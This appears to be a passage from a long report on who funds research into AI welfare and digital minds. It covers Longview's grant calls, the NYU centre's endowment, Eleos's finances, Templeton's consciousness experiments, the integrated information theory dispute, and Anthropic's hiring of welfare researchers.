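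The number of grantmakers probably matters more than their training. If there were ten grantmakers in ten organisations, a researcher whom one of them misunderstood could apply to the others. When there are only a few, the same misjudgement can end a project. One person's change of mind can also change what thousands of readers learn about the field's priorities. Freitas-Groff said the points about valence, self-reports, agents and society's response were updates to his views that had informed the drafting of the 2026 call.

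Longview has not said who else read the research fellowship and project applications. For the 2026 career fellowships, it named Future Impact Group, which matches early-career researchers with experienced ones. The group's *AI Philosophy* lists projects led by several prominent researchers in the field, including Patrick Butlin on AI agency and moral status, Lucius Caviola on people's views about digital minds, and Derek Shiller on estimating the probability that AI systems are conscious.

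The group therefore knows the subject much better than a general grantmaker would, but it also has other ties to the funding. The 2026 call mentions participants in the group's programme as people who might apply for a career fellowship, and Longview Philanthropy has described the group to donors as a strong funding opportunity. The group's reviewers could have to compare their own former fellows with strangers. Funders in small fields often have this problem, and they usually handle it by having reviewers step aside when a former student applies. Longview has not published a recusal rule for the career fellowships.

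### What the two rounds paid for

By early October 2026 Longview had published no list of awards from either round, so the public evidence comes mostly from recipients.

Austin Meek, a doctoral candidate at the University of Delaware, names two funders: the Digital Sentience Consortium and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. He divides his time between researching how to monitor and control AI systems and building evaluations for digital minds. He previously trained at MATS, an AI safety mentorship programme. He closely resembles the applicant Longview described as ideal, but he is only one recipient, and the others may differ.

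The second known case, the University of Toronto's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative*, is more surprising. It is a three-year pilot project starting in autumn 2026, with Longview's support and a core team of four philosophers. Its theoretical questions include what artificial experiences would be like and how to model them. It isn't clear which round funded it, if either did. The start date is so close to the 2026 deadline that the money may have come from elsewhere at Longview.

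The Toronto project shows that Longview funds philosophers, including some who work on theory. The project is consistent with the restriction in the 2026 call because the team also plans to study AI welfare and the risks from more capable AI. One member works on the nature of pain, which is directly relevant to valence, and another works on AI safety and governance. The sceptical philosopher with the book about living things would find it harder to point to similar work in her application.

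The first round attracted more good projects than its funders paid for. Longview advertised $2.5 million of leftover projects through its Digital Sentience Fund, enough to pay ten research fellows for two years each at the highest direct rate in the 2025 call. Longview has not said how much of the $2.5 million it later raised.

It illustrated the work that donors could support with a wide range of examples:

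- a neuroscientist or machine learning researcher testing AI systems for proposed signs of consciousness
- a nonprofit founder planning a new AI welfare organisation
- a book tour for the philosopher Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*
- policy professionals in the UK and the EU who want to move into the field
- a study of which public messages about AI sentience work best

The leftover projects had passed Longview's review, so whether they got funded depended on what donors liked. A donor who wants quick results might choose the book tour over the laboratory work, whichever Longview thought more valuable. Letting Longview's staff choose instead protects work that is hard to explain to donors, but gives even more influence to the few people who already write the calls and select the applicants.

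## The people and organisations that receive the money

A few nonprofits and university centres do most of the research on digital minds, and most of them have only a handful of staff. Two of them, New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy and Eleos AI Research, jointly sponsored *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* in 2024. They do similar work, but the centre has a permanent endowment, while Eleos depends on new donations.

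| Organisation | Main work on digital minds | What is known about its money |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, New York University | Papers on animal and AI minds, an annual summit | $6 million endowment |
| Eleos AI Research | Reports, assessments of AI models, an annual conference | $762,250 in revenue in 2024 |
| Rethink Priorities | A model for estimating whether AI systems are conscious | $7.5 million core budget for 2026, for all its subjects |
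| Sentience Institute | Surveys of public opinion | Was seeking more donations in 2022 |
| Sentient Futures | Conferences and fellowships on animals and AI | $40,000 from one fundraiser |
| Future Impact Group | Projects that pair new researchers with mentors | Longview has recommended it to donors |
| Cambridge Digital Minds | An online course and a residential fellowship | Operational help from a partner nonprofit |

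### The New York University endowment

Jeff Sebo, an associate professor of environmental studies, launched the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy as a smaller programme in autumn 2022. In May 2024 The Navigation Fund gave it $5 million and Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic) gave $1 million, according to the centre's *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*. The university then made the programme a permanent centre.

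The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, provided about 78% of the $6.4 million in recorded grants for machine sentience. Good Ventures and Polaris together provided about $1.4 million, or 22%. The Navigation Fund has no clear tie to effective altruism, although it shares the movement's interest in AI safety and farmed animals. The undisclosed awards from Longview's two calls could change these percentages considerably.

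The announcement invites other donors to add to the endowment. It gives no payout rate and mentions no conditions on what the centre may study. At the usual rate of 4 to 5% a year, the endowment would pay out $240,000 to $300,000. If the endowment earned 7% a year and prices rose by 3%, the university could spend about 4% a year indefinitely. If it spent 5%, the endowment would lose about 1% of its purchasing power each year, or 18% over 20 years.

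This income can support a small team. In early 2026 the centre was hiring a full-time researcher to manage its projects and a part-time research scholar, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. Pay and benefits for these two jobs could use most of a year's payout. Sebo's job probably doesn't depend on the endowment, since he is also a professor at the university.

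The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy works on both AI systems and animals. Three of the five papers it lists from November 2024 to June 2025 are about AI. If the centre spent its money in the same proportion, the endowment would provide $144,000 to $180,000 a year for work on AI. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University, told Washington Square News (2024) that the centre was "a game changer for research in animal mind and cognition".

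The donors could have paid for more research sooner by making ordinary grants. $6 million spread over ten years would have paid for $600,000 of work a year, at least twice the endowment's likely income, but would then have run out. A donor who expects companies to make the most important decisions about AI within a few years might prefer ordinary grants.

The main advantage of an endowment is that it can outlast a donor's interest. Sebo called the endowment a "permanent runway" in a press release that Washington Square News quoted. The Navigation Fund has since handed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, but the centre keeps the money it already has.

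### Eleos's first-year accounts

Eleos began in 2024 and has no endowment. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, gives the following figures for its first year.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations | $762,000 |
| Other revenue | $250 |
| Salaries and benefits | $251,897 |
| Other expenses | $48,098 |
| Left at the end of the year | $462,255 |

The public version of the return withholds the donors' names. The donations total exactly $762,000. They may have been a few large gifts, since many small ones would rarely add up to such a round number. Adding them to the recorded grants would bring the field's known funding to about $7.2 million, though nobody outside Eleos can tell how much of the added money came from effective altruists.

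The totals are probably reliable because they match the cash Eleos held at the end of the year. The staff entries are harder to interpret. Eleos reported $224,897 in wages but no employees. It listed Kyle Fish as president, working ten hours a week, and Robert Long as vice president, working five, both without pay. Eleos may have paid its staff through another company, or it may have made mistakes on its first return.

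Eleos spent $299,995 in 2024, almost exactly what a 5% payout from the New York University endowment would provide. The two organisations could therefore have paid for about the same amount of work, but the university centre can expect similar income every year. If donations had stopped at the end of 2024, Eleos's reserves would have lasted about 18 months at that year's rate of spending. This estimate assumes that the spending covered a full year. If it covered only six months, for example, the reserves would have lasted about nine.

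Eleos has grown quickly since then. Long is now executive director, and the senior staff include Rosie Campbell, who previously worked at OpenAI, Patrick Butlin, and Dillon Plunkett, a cognitive scientist. In June 2026 Eleos was recruiting machine learning scientists at $201,634 to $428,982 a year, according to its *Research Scientist* job listing. Two scientists on the lowest salary would cost $403,268 before benefits, more than Eleos spent in all of 2024. Its yearly budget is now probably well over $1 million.

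One scientist at the top of Eleos's salary range would cost more than the university centre's endowment pays out in a year. Donors who give every year can let a nonprofit expand much faster, and they can stop if its work is poor. But they can also stop for reasons unrelated to its work, as Good Ventures did when it decided not to fund digital minds. Each person Eleos hires increases the amount it has to raise the following year.

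### Rethink Priorities and Sentience Institute

Rethink Priorities had a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and believed it could use at least $9.3 million. Its work on digital minds comes under "worldview investigations", one of several areas alongside global health, animal welfare and surveys. Rethink's appeal gives no separate figure for digital minds. If digital minds received a tenth of the core budget, that would be $750,000, two and a half times what Eleos spent in its first year.

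Rethink's main product on the subject is the Digital Consciousness Model, developed by its AI Cognition Initiative. Researchers score an AI system on more than 200 indicators from 13 competing theories of consciousness, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. This lets them compare systems without first deciding which theory is right.

Rethink Priorities tells donors that gifts of $10,000 to $50,000 can determine whether some upcoming projects go ahead.

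Sentience Institute mainly studies what people think about AI systems. The institute says it has used its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey for papers in psychology, public policy and human-computer interaction, and that it ran another wave in 2025. In one of its 2026 papers, people gave more moral consideration to AI systems they perceived as sentient than to those they perceived as autonomous.

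Many researchers measure opinion cheaply by surveying people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The institute's researchers also found that Prolific samples may significantly underestimate public moral concern for AI compared with nationally representative samples. If they are right, some earlier surveys understated this concern.

### The organisations that train newcomers

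Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, brings together people interested in the future of animals and AI. The organisation says that in 2025 it held three conferences with more than 1,600 participants in total, and trained 100 fellows from over 300 applications. Its matching fundraiser raised $40,000, twice its goal. That is little for an organisation with this many participants, so it almost certainly has other income, such as grants or ticket sales.

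Sentient Futures also counts the mention of nonhuman welfare in the European Union's code of practice for AI as a policy win. The organisation deserves some of the credit, but The Digital Minds Newsletter also credits people at Anima International, the researcher Adrià Moret, and others who made similar recommendations.

In early 2026, Future Impact Group's mentors on AI sentience came from Eleos, the New York University centre, Sentience Institute, Rethink Priorities, Anthropic, Oxford and the Australian National University. Four of these organisations are among the other six recipients in the table above.

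Lucius Caviola launched Cambridge Digital Minds in early 2026 at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The programme started an online introductory course in May and scheduled a week-long residential fellowship for August. PRISM, a nonprofit that began with money from the company Conscium, provides operational support for both.

### How many people work in the field

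Freitas-Groff's 2025 estimate of a few dozen full-time workers appears to be the most recent published count. Event attendance gives some idea of the field's size, but each event attracted a different mix of people.

| Event | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Eleos workshop, early 2025 | About 30 | "Key thinkers" in the field |
| New York University summit, April 2026 | About 80 | People interested in animal minds as well as AI |
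| Sentient Futures conferences, 2025 | More than 1,600 over three conferences | A broad audience for animal welfare and AI, perhaps including repeat visitors |

Another approach is to count the staff named in the newsletter and on the organisations' own pages. This gives 13 people: five at Eleos, three at Sentience Institute, two at the New York University centre, and one each at Rethink, Cambridge Digital Minds and Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit that Cameron Berg founded in early 2026. The count is a minimum for the field because it leaves out fellows, company employees, most academics and staff not named in those sources. But it includes people such as Sebo who spend much of their time on other work.

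Built In, a jobs website, lists four employees at Eleos AI Research. That matches the number of known senior staff but probably leaves out others, such as Larissa Schiavo, who represented Eleos on a podcast in 2025.

The best estimate of how many people work full-time on digital minds is still the 2025 figure of a few dozen. The number has probably risen, because Longview has paid for new fellows and several organisations have been hiring, but it is probably still below 100. Many more people work on the subject part-time, such as Austin Meek, who also does research on AI control.

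The field is small enough that one person makes a large difference. If 40 people work full-time on digital minds, losing one to another subject shrinks the workforce by 2.5%. The four known senior staff at Eleos would make up a tenth of it.

### The closed institutes at Oxford

Long and Butlin both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Butlin also worked at the university's Global Priorities Institute before joining Eleos, according to MATS's *Patrick Butlin*.

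The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute had closed by the end of 2025. The latter's website still has two sections of papers on digital minds.

The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. A wealthy donor could not have solved this problem, because the institute needed the faculty's permission to raise and spend money.

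The same could happen in New York, where the university could close Sebo's centre or merge it with another. The endowment gives the centre some protection, because a university generally has to keep using such a gift for the purpose the donor specified. Oxford's example also shows an advantage of Eleos's independence. The nonprofit has to keep finding donors, but no faculty can stop it from hiring.

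### Who wrote the two best-known reports

Butlin and Long led *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 19-author report on AI systems and theories of consciousness published in August 2023. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, published in November 2024, has ten authors. Three people worked on both reports, so together they have 26 different authors.

The table shows the three who worked on both reports and four other authors of the 2024 report whose careers connect the organisations.

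| Author | Reports | Position when writing or earlier | Later position or other tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Butlin | Both | The two Oxford institutes | Senior research lead at Eleos |
| Robert Long | Both | Future of Humanity Institute, then Eleos | Executive director of Eleos |
| Jonathan Birch | Both | London School of Economics | Wrote two 2025 papers with Sebo |
| Jeff Sebo | 2024 | Director of the New York University centre | Adviser to Eleos |
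| Kyle Fish | 2024 | President of Eleos | Anthropic |
| Toni Sims | 2024 | Researcher at the New York University centre | Previously a research fellow at Longview |
| David Chalmers | 2024 | Professor at New York University | Affiliate of Sebo's centre |

AbeBooks' author biography, *Jeff Sebo*, mentions Sebo's role at Eleos but does not explain what he does there. The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's *Staff* says Sims worked at Longview and directed research for Animal Charity Evaluators. She had left Longview before she worked on the report, so this career connection is not evidence that Longview influenced what she wrote.

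The earlier report had a much wider group of authors, including the neuroscientists Stephen Fleming, Chris Frith and Liad Mudrik, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most of them had established university careers and did not need a grant for research on digital minds to keep working. Another author, the philosopher Jonathan Simon, worked at the Université de Montréal. His involvement strengthens the case that Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants helped pay for the report, but does not prove it.

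The 2024 report came from a narrower group. At least six of its ten authors have held a position at one of the two organisations that sponsored it, if affiliates and later jobs count. The New York University centre had received its endowment six months before the report, and on its 2024 tax return, Eleos described the report as an accomplishment. Money from The Navigation Fund, Polaris and Eleos's unnamed donors, and help from Anthropic, therefore probably supported the work. No public breakdown shows how much each contributed.

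The 2023 report had two lead authors, both of whom now work at Eleos. Eleos gained two of the most experienced people in the field, but a funder who wants an outside opinion on its research now has two fewer people to ask.

The same researchers keep working together. In 2025 Long, Sebo and Sims published a paper on whether AI safety conflicts with AI welfare, and Caviola, Sebo and Birch published one on how society will respond to the idea of conscious AI. Sebo's centre hosted a workshop on Rethink's Digital Consciousness Model. Researchers who study the same problem often write together, but in a field this small, a few of them can account for a large share of what a newcomer reads.

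### How a newcomer meets the same people

The overlap is easiest to see from a newcomer's perspective. A philosophy student might begin with Caviola's online course at Cambridge, read *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, and then apply to Future Impact Group for one of its three projects with Sebo's centre. These projects cover the embodiment of digital minds, how to count them, and the ethics of doing research on them.

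If she preferred experiments, she could apply to MATS, the AI safety mentorship programme, where Campbell, Plunkett and Butlin of Eleos were mentors in the summer and autumn of 2026. MATS is also open to people who don't want to do research. Its *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* invites generalists to help Eleos organise events, such as a workshop on AI welfare for legal experts.

By then she would have met many of the people who could write her a reference. If she applied for one of Longview's career fellowships in 2026, Future Impact Group would help review her application. The Digital Minds Newsletter described the group as Longview's partner on those fellowships.

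Each step in this story has a documented example, but the links between the steps are weaker than they may appear. The group has many mentors, and a mentor on one of its projects may not review applications. There is no public evidence that Sebo, Long or Butlin chooses Longview's fellows. Their influence comes mainly from choosing students and projects, and from writing references.

Rethink Priorities is the clearest case of a recipient advising funders. Alongside its request for donations, it offers donors a free call about how its research can inform their giving. Open Philanthropy had funded Rethink's moral weight research partly to inform giving. A donor who takes Rethink's advice could still give to another organisation, but Rethink has an interest in donors thinking that the subjects it studies matter.

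Some researchers also report on the field. Caviola helps write The Digital Minds Newsletter, which covers his own programme at Cambridge and the other main recipients. Its writers acknowledge their own projects, and their reporting is useful because few outsiders follow the subject closely. But much of the public information about who is hiring, publishing and receiving money comes from people who work in the field.

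Both Eleos and the New York University centre also have personal ties to effective altruism's institutions. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours served unpaid on Eleos's board for two hours a week, according to the 2024 tax return. Sofia Fogel, who coordinated the university centre, had edited text for the 80,000 Hours podcast and managed Animal Charity Evaluators. She therefore already knew the movement when the centre hired her, though neither earlier job gave her a say over the centre's grants.

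Some of this overlap is hard to avoid, because a funder that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant might have no qualified reviewers left. It could instead use specialists from nearby subjects, such as animal consciousness or machine learning, who would know less about digital minds but have less reason to favour particular applicants.

Some groups depend less on this network. The California Institute for Machine Consciousness held an assembly in May 2026 with more than 50 speakers, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the biologist Michael Levin and the AI researcher Joscha Bach. Long had spoken at another of its events a month earlier, so the two circles overlap. A researcher who disagreed with everyone at Eleos and New York University could still find colleagues at the institute, but probably not a grant as large as Longview's.

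## Why other funders have paid for little of this work

A researcher on digital minds who fails to get a grant from Longview has few obvious places to apply next. Several funders spend far more than Longview does on consciousness or on AI, but they usually fund the two subjects separately. Science funders pay for experiments on brains, and large foundations interested in AI pay for work on how it affects people.

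### Universities and public agencies

Universities probably contribute more to the field than appears in any list of grants, because they pay the salaries of professors, including most of those who wrote the 2023 report on AI consciousness. If 20 professors each cost their universities $150,000 a year and spent a fifth of their time on digital minds, that time would be worth $600,000 a year, at least twice the likely income from New York University's endowment. But a salary doesn't pay for research assistants or computing, so a professor who wants to run experiments still needs a grant.

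Public science agencies could fund this work, but in the United States they seem to have offered few funding opportunities for consciousness research of any kind. Brian Odegaard, a consciousness researcher, described his efforts to change this in PAC Lab's September 2023 *Statement on the IIT Letter*. He and a colleague had run a workshop in Washington and contacted staff at the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, and the research offices of the Air Force and Navy. He found their reactions encouraging and thought American researchers "may finally have more opportunities" for funding from these agencies.

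If the agencies needed persuading to fund research on consciousness in people, who can describe their experiences, they would probably need more persuading to fund it in machines. This is one scientist's impression, though, and covers only American agencies. European and British research councils may be more willing.

Public spending is also hard to count. A project on AI consciousness might be listed under philosophy, neuroscience or robotics, and a project on "machine awareness" might be about a robot that keeps track of its own position. Some public money reaches people in the field. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has supported Austin Meek, although this may be for his work on controlling AI systems.

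Donors who care about animal sentience, such as the Jeremy Coller Foundation, have a reason to be interested too, since pain is hard to recognise in crabs and machines for some of the same reasons. But they may prefer to help animals first, as some effective altruists do.

### Templeton's contests between theories

The Templeton World Charity Foundation committed $30 million to a programme on the science of consciousness, more than four times the $6.4 million in recorded grants for machine sentience.

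Most of the programme's large projects are adversarial collaborations. The foundation brings supporters of rival theories together at a workshop, where they look for an experiment whose result their theories predict differently. They write down in advance what each theory predicts and what would count as a failure. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* lists six workshops, five of which led to a grant.

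| Workshop | Theories discussed | Date of grant |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Integrated information, global workspace and higher-order theories | May 2019 |
| October 2019 | Integrated information and global workspace, in animals | December 2021 |
| October 2019 | First-order and higher-order theories | November 2020 |
| January 2020 | Integrated information and a theory based on quantum physics | None, because the group found no suitable experiment |
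| May 2020 | Integrated information and predictive processing | March 2021 |
| May and August 2021 | Four higher-order theories | December 2023 |

The first project compared two theories. According to integrated information theory, a system's consciousness depends on how strongly its parts influence one another as a whole. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

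*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the main results. The team showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors, or electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

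Supporters of integrated information theory expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the person saw the picture. The areas stayed active but did not stay synchronised. Supporters of global workspace theory expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, but only the first occurred. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether the picture was a face or an object, but not about which face or object it was.

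Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winning theory and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The foundation's description of the project, *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, had said that success would mean "decisive, field-transformative evidence" for one theory and against the other.

The experiment was useful because it showed which of each side's claims the evidence challenged, but it provided little evidence about machines. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested each theory's claims about where in the brain consciousness is located. A theorist can give up those claims and keep the core, which is the only part that could apply to a computer. A computer has no prefrontal cortex, but it could run a program that broadcasts information widely.

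None of the five project descriptions mentions machines. The second project will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, according to *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

The foundation also made smaller grants. In a 2021 call for proposals, also titled *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, it offered up to $230,000 each to as many as 15 projects. In July 2022, it announced eight awards worth about $1.84 million in total (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2022). Judging by their titles, the projects cover subjects such as sleep, vision and the decision to move, and none is about AI.

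The call did not exclude AI. Applicants had to propose a key experimental question, which a computer scientist could have done. The foundation rejected applications with below-median review scores and then chose about half of the rest at random, so a good proposal on machines could have been rejected by chance. Nobody outside the foundation knows whether it received such a proposal.

Templeton also pays for work on machines when the subject is intelligence. Its Diverse Intelligences programme covers animal, human and machine intelligence, and it has supported a Princeton hub called "Natural and Artificial Minds", led by Tom Griffiths. Intelligence is easier to study than sentience because researchers can measure how well a system performs a task without knowing whether it feels anything.

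### The letter about pseudoscience

Three of Templeton's five large projects tested integrated information theory. Early results from the first project made headlines in June 2023, and some researchers objected to coverage that presented the theory as a leading one, as Scientific American reported in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. On September 15, 124 scholars posted a letter calling the theory pseudoscience.

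The signatories said that under the theory, a grid of connected logic gates could be conscious even while inactive, and that nobody could test the theory as a whole. They also worried about the theory's influence outside science, and Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes their concern about coma patients, abortion, and "current debates on AI sentience and its regulation".

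Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, hoped it would reach funders and policymakers, who he thought were too easily swayed by the media. Odegaard signed partly because of his Templeton-funded work with the American agencies. He did not know how to defend the theory's main claims to the officials he was trying to interest in the field, and he saw criticising a weak theory as a way to protect the reputation of the rest of the field.

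David Chalmers expected the opposite effect, warning that policymakers who heard that one theory was pseudoscience would conclude that all consciousness research was. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel feared another "consciousness winter", like the long period in the 20th century when, he says, even discussing consciousness seemed unscientific. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the Templeton experiment, pointed out that her team had falsified one of the theory's predictions, which suggests that the theory is testable.

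Mudrik's point is a good answer to anyone who says the theory makes no testable predictions. It is weaker against the signatories, because her team tested a claim about the brain and the signatories were objecting to the theory's core. Klincewicz, Cheng and other critics later argued in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (2025) that the core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth replied in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025), noting that consciousness had been an orthodox scientific subject for only three decades.

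People on both sides thought the dispute could affect funding, but neither side cited a grant lost because of it. Templeton made its fifth large grant three months after the letter. That is only weak evidence that the letter did no harm, because the project had held its workshops in 2021 and did not involve integrated information theory.

There is better evidence that the dispute hurt scientists personally. Odegaard lost sleep over it and received an email warning of "personal and professional consequences" for signing. He already had an academic job. Research on machine sentience depends on the same disputed theories and also requires applying them to computers, so a doctoral student who saw how established scientists treated one another might reasonably choose a safer subject.

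### Money for machines from elsewhere

The theory that the signatories attacked is also the basis of one project on machines that was funded from outside effective altruism. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, led the three-year project for the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, which has not disclosed the amount of its funding. According to the foundation's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, his team calculates and compares the integrated information in pairs of simple systems made of logic gates. In each pair, one system is a basic computer that exactly reproduces what the other does.

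Tononi's team expected to show that two systems can behave identically while only one is conscious, and that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain in detail. This contradicts functionalism, which Luke Muehlhauser assumed in his inquiry for Open Philanthropy. If Tononi is right and welfare requires consciousness, most concern about the welfare of today's AI systems is misplaced. But his conclusion depends on his theory, and the calculations on logic gates cannot show that the theory is true.

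Conscium, a commercial laboratory that studies conscious AI, provided the initial funding for PRISM, the nonprofit that supports Cambridge Digital Minds. Turner, who reported this in *New Nonprofit PRISM Launched To Investigate AI Sentience*, gives no amount and says PRISM was looking for other funders.

PRISM now also works with Rethink Priorities and lists The Digital Minds Newsletter among its projects. Conscium was therefore a new funder, but its money did not create a separate group of researchers.

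The Astera Institute has promised at least $600 million over ten years for its neuroscience programme (*Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). At an average of $60 million a year, the programme would spend as much in about six weeks as all the recorded grants for machine sentience combined. Astera's digital sentience grants are separate from this programme.

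Tsao is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Her team hypothesises that consciousness arises when the brain builds lasting symbols for objects and for the self, and combines them into a model of the world. The researchers plan to record the activity of large numbers of neurons, decode it, and then write patterns into the brain to see whether these produce the predicted experiences. This would be a much stronger test than finding that some activity usually accompanies an experience.

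Astera Institute's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* includes among its distant goals learning how to tell whether any system, biological or artificial, is conscious. If its hypothesis is right, the programme could eventually do more to establish whether machines are conscious than all of the field's dedicated grants. The results would still be difficult to apply to a computer. If researchers try to make a person see a face, she can confirm that she saw it, but a language model might produce the same report whether or not it saw anything.

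Astera also has a different aim from most people who study AI welfare. It wants to take consciousness "from evolved to engineered", while someone worried about suffering machines might want the same knowledge in order to avoid building them.

### Foundations that pay for work on AI

Humanity AI, a coalition of American funders, expects to raise more than $500 million over five years. It focuses on democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in grants to support the initiative, including $2 million to the AI Now Institute for work on national security and $1 million to the Pulitzer Center for journalism about AI.

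None of the eight grants MacArthur listed is for research on machine sentience. MacArthur called the list "representative", but the grants add up to exactly $10 million, so it is probably complete. Brookings, which published Mark MacCarthy's argument against spending money on AI welfare, receives $2 million for research on how AI is changing society. The London School of Economics, where Jonathan Birch works, receives $2 million for a forum on AI and social science.

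These grants equal only 2% of what the coalition plans to spend, so other members may have funded research on machine sentience or may do so later. Such research would not fit easily into any of the coalition's five areas. Philosophy belongs to the humanities, for instance, but the coalition describes its humanities area as a way to support human creativity and protect artists.

Other philanthropists have paid for research on brains and AI together. Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute* (2021) describes one such gift, from Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy. A donor interested in both can therefore spend a great deal without deciding whether machines might feel anything.

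### Possible reasons for the gap

The best-supported explanation for why the large AI foundations have funded little of this work is that they put people first. MacArthur says so directly when it describes Humanity AI as an effort to have AI "shaped by and for people". MacCarthy makes the argument in more detail, but he is a commentator who decides none of these grants. For public science agencies, this explanation is mostly conjecture. It is also incomplete, because governments pay for astronomy and other research with no immediate benefit to anyone.

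There is also direct evidence that people worry about their reputations. Scientists on both sides of the 2023 dispute said so, and Dustin Moskovitz said in 2024 that work on digital minds was a burden for its funders. Of these people, only Moskovitz was deciding whether to fund research on machines, and he is closely associated with effective altruism. It is not known whether the same worry has stopped a research council or another foundation from funding such research.

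There is still no accepted test for consciousness. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and he lost in 2023. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial Collaboration Drives Breakthroughs in Understanding Human Consciousness* counts 15 credible theories, and testing every pair against each other would take 105 experiments. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the first of these experiments exposed problems with the theories and a deeper problem with how scientists measure consciousness.

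But Templeton created the programme because the theories disagreed, so uncertainty did not deter it. The lack of a test is a greater obstacle to research on machines, because their reports about themselves are harder to trust than a person's. This makes it hard to write the kind of experimental question that Templeton required, although studies of models' self-reports offer one way to do it.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Templeton held its first workshop in 2018, and its open call closed in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Few neuroscientists at the time had a practical reason to propose an experiment on a chatbot. Large programmes can take years to plan and complete, so funders that run them will be slow to respond to new AI systems even if they don't object to the subject.

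Another plausible explanation is that machine sentience falls between disciplines. A neuroscientist reviewing a proposal may not be able to judge the machine learning, and a computer scientist may dismiss the philosophy. Templeton's requirement for an experiment would also have excluded most legal and philosophical work. However, its Diverse Intelligences programme exists to pay for research across disciplines. Under that programme, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Beyond the Turing Test* excludes projects within the remit of other major agencies, which should help a subject that no agency considers its own. Without records of rejected applications, this explanation is mostly conjecture.

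The explanation with the least support is that effective altruist money made other funding seem unnecessary. Recorded grants for machine sentience came to only $448,483 before May 2024, too little to convince a national agency that the subject was already well funded. The explanation has become more plausible since 2025, because a reviewer who knows about Longview's calls might think an applicant should apply there instead. But a new funder can also attract others by training people who can then write good applications.

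Much of the funding gap could exist because few researchers apply, even if no funder has decided against the field. If 40 researchers each sent one proposal a year to a public agency or a general foundation, and one in five succeeded, they would win eight grants a year. Those grants would be easy to miss if they were spread across several countries and disciplines. Records of rejected applications would help show whether reviewers or funders had turned down dozens of proposals or the field was still too small to submit more than a handful.

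## AI companies as employers, sources of wealth and subjects of study

Most large foundations have stayed out of research on machine sentience, but AI companies have begun to pay for it, mainly by hiring people who already study the subject. These companies also build the systems that researchers want to study, and one of them, Anthropic, has made a number of effective altruists very rich. A researcher might test Anthropic's models one year, apply for a grant from one of its shareholders the next, and later take a job there.

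### Anthropic's hires

Anthropic took an early interest in AI welfare. It supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, in which Long and colleagues quote Sam Bowman, a safety research lead at the company. Speaking for himself, Bowman argued that Anthropic needed to "lay the groundwork for AI welfare commitments".

Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, was already working at Anthropic when it was published. He joined the alignment science team in September 2024 to develop guidelines for how Anthropic and other companies should approach AI welfare, according to Slashdot's *Is 'AI Welfare' the New Frontier In Ethics?*, which summarises an article in Transformer.

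Supporters of the report wanted companies to prepare for the possibility of AI welfare, so they can reasonably call Anthropic's hiring of Fish to do so a success. The hire also made it harder to separate the company from its outside advisers. Fish can study Claude in ways that few outsiders can, but employers usually have some say over what their staff publish.

Anthropic later hired Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI systems could be moral patients. He helped write Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and which the company uses in training. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, the other writers included Amanda Askell, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and several Claude models. Karnofsky previously led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk.

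In the constitution, Anthropic says it wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the chance that Claude is a moral patient. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares parts of the constitution to a manifesto for the AI welfare movement. Few academic papers on digital minds have more than a few thousand readers, while millions of people use a model trained on this document. Carlsmith and Karnofsky may therefore have had more influence on what the public hears about AI consciousness than any grant in the field.

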